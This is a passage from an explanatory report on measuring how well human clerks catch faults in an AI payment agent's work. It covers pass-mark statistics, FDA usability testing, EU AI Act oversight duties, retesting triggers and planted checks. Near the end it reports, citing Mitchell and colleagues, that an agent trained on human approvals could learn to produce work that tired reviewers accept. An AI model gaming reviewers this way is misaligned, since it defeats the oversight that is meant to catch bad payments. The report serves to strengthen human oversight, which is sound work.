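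The same reasoning applies to the viewer's 80% pass mark. Suppose 60 clerks each see one record with forged bank details. If 48 catch the forgery, the hit rate in the test is 80%, but the true rate could be as low as about 70%. At least 54 of the 60 have to catch it to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80%.

### Most flags are wrong when faults are rare

At the two limits just calculated, a customer's month would look like this:

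| | Clerk holds it | Clerk accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound payments | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 holds (7.5%) are right. The colleague who rechecks them will see about 12 false alarms for every real fault, and may start to release payments without checking them. The company therefore also needs to test the recheck, using mostly sound payments.

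The test of the viewer would not reveal this problem. If 3 of the 40 records in the test are faulty, 39% of holds will be right at the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. The company has to recalculate that percentage using the proportion of faulty records that customers will see.

Catching more faults hardly helps, because even with a perfect hit rate, only 10 of 109 holds would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would make 8 of 28 holds right and save the customer about 26 hours of rechecking a month.

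### How medical device makers test for use errors

Makers of medical devices have long had to decide whether people can use a product safely enough to sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a method in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The guidance isn't legally binding, but it describes the evidence that FDA reviewers look for.

The method starts by identifying critical tasks, the ones that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or not at all. FDA chooses them by how severe the harm would be, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate in advance. A rare task can therefore be critical. For the transcript viewer, checking a changed bank account would be critical, while sorting records by date would not.

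The final test covers every critical task with the finished design. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and treats groups as distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. The maker's employees shouldn't take part unless they are the only users. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait between an hour and several days before the test so that they have time to forget some of it. They don't think aloud during the test, because people don't do that at work.

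Observers record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before any harm results. They then ask the participant what happened. In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Two others do the task correctly but say that the same screen confused them. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again. A success rate alone would not have shown that those two were confused.

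FDA chose 15 because, in the 60-person study cited earlier, every set of 15 people found at least 90% of the problems. The test is meant to find design flaws, and FDA says explicitly that it has no numerical acceptance criteria. Fifteen successes therefore don't show that use errors are rare. Any error that could cause serious harm needs an explanation, and FDA expects the maker to change the design if a practical change would reduce the error.

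A checking tool needs this analysis as well as a numerical pass mark. People will always miss some faults, so the company has to know how many. But if 54 of 60 clerks caught a forgery and the other six all overlooked the same small link, the company should fix the link even though the viewer passed.

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, also covers formative and summative evaluation. The current edition of FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), came out in August. According to Research Collective, a consultancy, it brings FDA's definitions closer to IEC 62366-1 and removes an outline for the test report, which effectively moved to a separate guidance document. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA's expectations for final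 testing have not fundamentally changed.

### Adapting the method to tools that change often

A company may replace the model behind an AI tool every few months, while a medical device may keep the same design for years. FDA's briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains what device makers should submit after a change. An infusion pump with a new touchscreen for programming it needs a new user test. A maker that improves the detection algorithm in software for finding gut lesions needs to submit only a short statement and summary, as long as the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labeling stay the same. The guidance covers what makers submit to FDA and doesn't reduce the testing they have to do for themselves.

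The rule for the lesion software would work badly for a transcript viewer. Suppose a new model writes the summaries in the viewer. The screen looks the same, but the summaries are more fluent and leave out different things. Clerks may trust them more and open fewer emails. A better agent could cause a similar problem even if the viewer stayed the same, because its mistakes would be rarer and harder to notice.

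The company should therefore treat the model's output as part of the interface. The test report should name the version of every model involved, and customers should keep the tested version until the company has checked the new one. For a routine update, the company could run the old and new versions on the same stored records and compare what the summaries mention. If the new summaries no longer mention a changed bank account, clerks need to repeat that part of the test. The company also needs to keep unused faults in reserve, because clerks who have taken part before may remember the old ones.

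### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. This group would include an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that pays suppliers.

Article 13 requires the provider, which puts the system on the market, to give clear and understandable instructions to the deployer, the organization that uses it. The instructions must cover the system's limitations and the measures for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively. A transcript viewer supplied with a hiring agent could be one of those tools. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret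 its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a weaker requirement than catching wrong outputs, because a training slide could make every reviewer aware of the bias without changing how many faults they miss.

Neither article requires a user test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways compliance testing might develop. An auditor could use a checklist, checking for example that there is a stop button and that the reviewer has been trained. This is cheap, but the reviewer may still miss most errors even if every item is met. Alternatively, researchers could observe whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. That requires expertise many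 small companies lack, and the result may not apply in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a study when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

A clear answer on a checklist can still be wrong. It would be safer to decide whether a study is necessary based on the possible harm. The provider could run the full test once, and each deployer could repeat a small part of it with its own staff.

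European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight. The contents list in the edition from DIN, Germany's standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes separate clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The second heading suggests that the final standard may require some kind of test, but it doesn't show whether the test would involve real users or set a pass mark. The text may still change, as DIN gave 7 October 2026 as the end of the comment period. ISO/IEC 42105, an international document offering guidance on oversight, is also listed as a draft in DIN's *Information technology* (2025). So no final standard for the Act's oversight duties requires a user test yet.

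Companies have more time to prepare than under the original law. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

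### What to do after a failed test

Suppose 55 of 60 accounts clerks catch the forged bank details, but only 41 of 60 small-firm owners who keep their own books do. The viewer passes for clerks and fails for owners. The company can redesign the viewer, automate the check, train the owners, sell only to firms with clerks, or stop claiming that the viewer protects anyone.

The FDA prefers a safer design to a warning, and ranks written information and training last because people forget what they learn. If most owners who missed the forgery never opened the forged email, the company could display the email next to the bank details, as suggested earlier for clerks, and test again.

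The company could also take the decision away from the owner by having the software block every payment to a changed account until someone phones the supplier on a number already on file. The FDA includes automating error-prone tasks among the safer designs, but the company would still have to test what owners do when the software blocks a payment, because some might phone the number in the forged email.

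Training is a reasonable choice if owners open the email but don't know what to look for. After a failed test, FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version, or a promise of extra training unless the maker has data showing that the training works. In another of FDA's invented examples, several people skip a disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". More instruction probably wouldn't change their behavior.

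Selling only to firms with clerks works if the company can control who uses the viewer. A line in the manual won't stop a firm from giving the job to its owner when the clerk leaves. The contract could require a named clerk, and the software could ask for a second approval when anyone else accepts a payment.

If none of this works, the company can still sell the viewer as a convenient way to read records, but can no longer count it as a safeguard. Without protection from the review, about five bad payments a month would get past the bank, instead of the one that customers agreed to accept. The company would need another safeguard or would have to stop the agent from making payments by itself.

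Whatever the company chooses, it should report every test, including the failures. A viewer with a true hit rate of exactly 80% has about a 3% chance of reaching 54 out of 60. If the company tests the viewer five times without improving it, the viewer has about a 15% chance of passing at least once.

### When to test again

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test of human oversight, and whether an update or a change of staff should prompt one. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system can become outdated when its data, model or working conditions change. For the transcript viewer, the company could use these triggers:

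| Trigger | Why the old result may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New layout, wording or default button | Clerks may overlook different evidence | Repeat the tasks that the change affects |
| New model in the agent or viewer | Faults and summaries may look different | Compare stored records, then retest clerks on anything that changed |
| New group of users or less training | The tested clerks no longer represent the users | Run the full test with the new group |
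| Much longer queues | Clerks have less time for each record | Repeat the test at the new pace |
| The loss of another safeguard | The pass mark rises | Recalculate the mark before testing anyone |
| A serious fault that a clerk missed at work | The test may have left out that kind of fault | Add it to the test and find the cause |
| A year without any of these | Small changes may have added up | Run a short test with new faults |

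A company could easily overlook the loss of another safeguard because the viewer itself would not have changed. If the bank stopped its own checks, the pass mark would rise from 80% to 90%. The old test result of 55 out of 60 shows only that the true hit rate is above about 83%, so it would no longer justify selling the viewer.

### Planted checks after release

A company can also keep measuring the hit rate after release by adding known faults to people's ordinary work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this for people who oversee AI agents. They suggest that someone who misses a fault could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Their position paper doesn't test how well these responses work.

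One miss is weak evidence that someone has become careless. A clerk who catches 90% of faults still has a 65% chance of missing at least one of the next ten. Combining all the clerks' results gives stronger evidence. Suppose a customer plants 20 faults a month and investigates if clerks catch 15 or fewer. If the true hit rate stays at 90%, the customer will investigate without cause in about 4% of months. If the rate falls to 70%, the customer has about a 76% chance of noticing within the month.

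Planting 20 faults a month would triple the number of faulty records that clerks see, from 10 to 30. This may usefully keep them more alert, but the measured hit rate then applies only while the checks continue. Clerks may also learn to recognize the planted records. If every forged email comes from the same invented supplier, they can score 100% without getting any better at spotting real forgeries.

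Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. They also warn that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). The earlier precautions, such as showing managers only group results and blocking any planted payment that a clerk accepts, still apply. The company should also tell clerks that planted checks exist, agree in writing not to use the results in appraisals, remove the planted records from the accounts and pay for the time spent reviewing them.

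The company must also keep planted faults out of the agent's training data. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent trained on people's approvals could learn to produce work that tired reviewers accept. If a clerk accepts a planted forgery and the company counts this as a success, it trains the agent to make that mistake.

Other warning signs are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, fewer disagreements with the agent, and reviewers who no longer ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. Like the rising approval rates in code review, these signs are ambiguous, so the company should use them only to decide when to plant more faults.

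### A completed test report

The FDA's old outline put the conclusion at the top of the report, which suits a busy buyer. The report below, on the invented transcript viewer, also starts with its conclusion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Release to firms where an accounts clerk reviews payments. Do not release to owners who keep their own books. |
| **Tool** | Transcript viewer 2.0, with payment agent 5.1 and summary model 3.4 |
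| **User's decision** | Accept a payment or hold it for a recheck |
| **Harm** | A missed fault loses about $4,000. A false alarm costs 20 minutes. |
| **Other safeguards** | The bank stops half of the bad payments that clerks accept, according to last year's records. |
| **Pass mark, set before the test** | For each kind of fault, a hit rate above 80% with 95% confidence (at least 54 of 60). A false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. |
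| **Participants** | 60 clerks and 60 owners from 31 firms. None had seen the viewer before or worked for the company. |
| **Material** | 40 records each, with 3 planted faults in varying order. The viewer displayed all the evidence correctly. |
| **Conditions** | Normal pace, ordinary training the day before, no warning about planted faults, full debriefing afterwards |
| **Clerks' hits** | Forged bank details 55 of 60; wrong amount 57 of 60; missing approval 54 of 60. **Pass.** |
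| **Owners' hits** | Forged bank details 41 of 60; wrong amount 56 of 60; missing approval 38 of 60. **Fail.** |
| **False alarms** | Clerks 7% (upper bound 9%), **pass**. Owners 14%, **fail**. |
| **Causes of clerks' 14 misses** | Nine did not open the evidence. Five opened it and misread it. |
| **Changes still to make** | Display the email beside any new bank details, then retest that task with clerks before release. |
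| **Expected in use** | With 10 faults in 1,000 payments, clerks hold about 78, of which 9 are faulty. Fewer than one bad payment a month gets past both the clerks and the bank. |
| **Limits** | Faults were 7.5 times as common as at work. Clerks caught 54 of their 60 first faults, so suspicion probably had little effect. The test lasted two hours and cannot show what happens after months of use. |
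| **Previous tests** | One. Version 1.8 failed on forged bank details, with 44 of 60 clerks catching them. |
| **Checks after release** | 20 planted faults a month at each of three volunteer firms. Investigate if clerks at a firm catch 15 or fewer. |
| **Test again if** | The layout, models, users, workload or bank's checks change, a clerk misses a serious fault, or a year passes. |
| **Approved by** | The head of payments risk, who did not work on the viewer |
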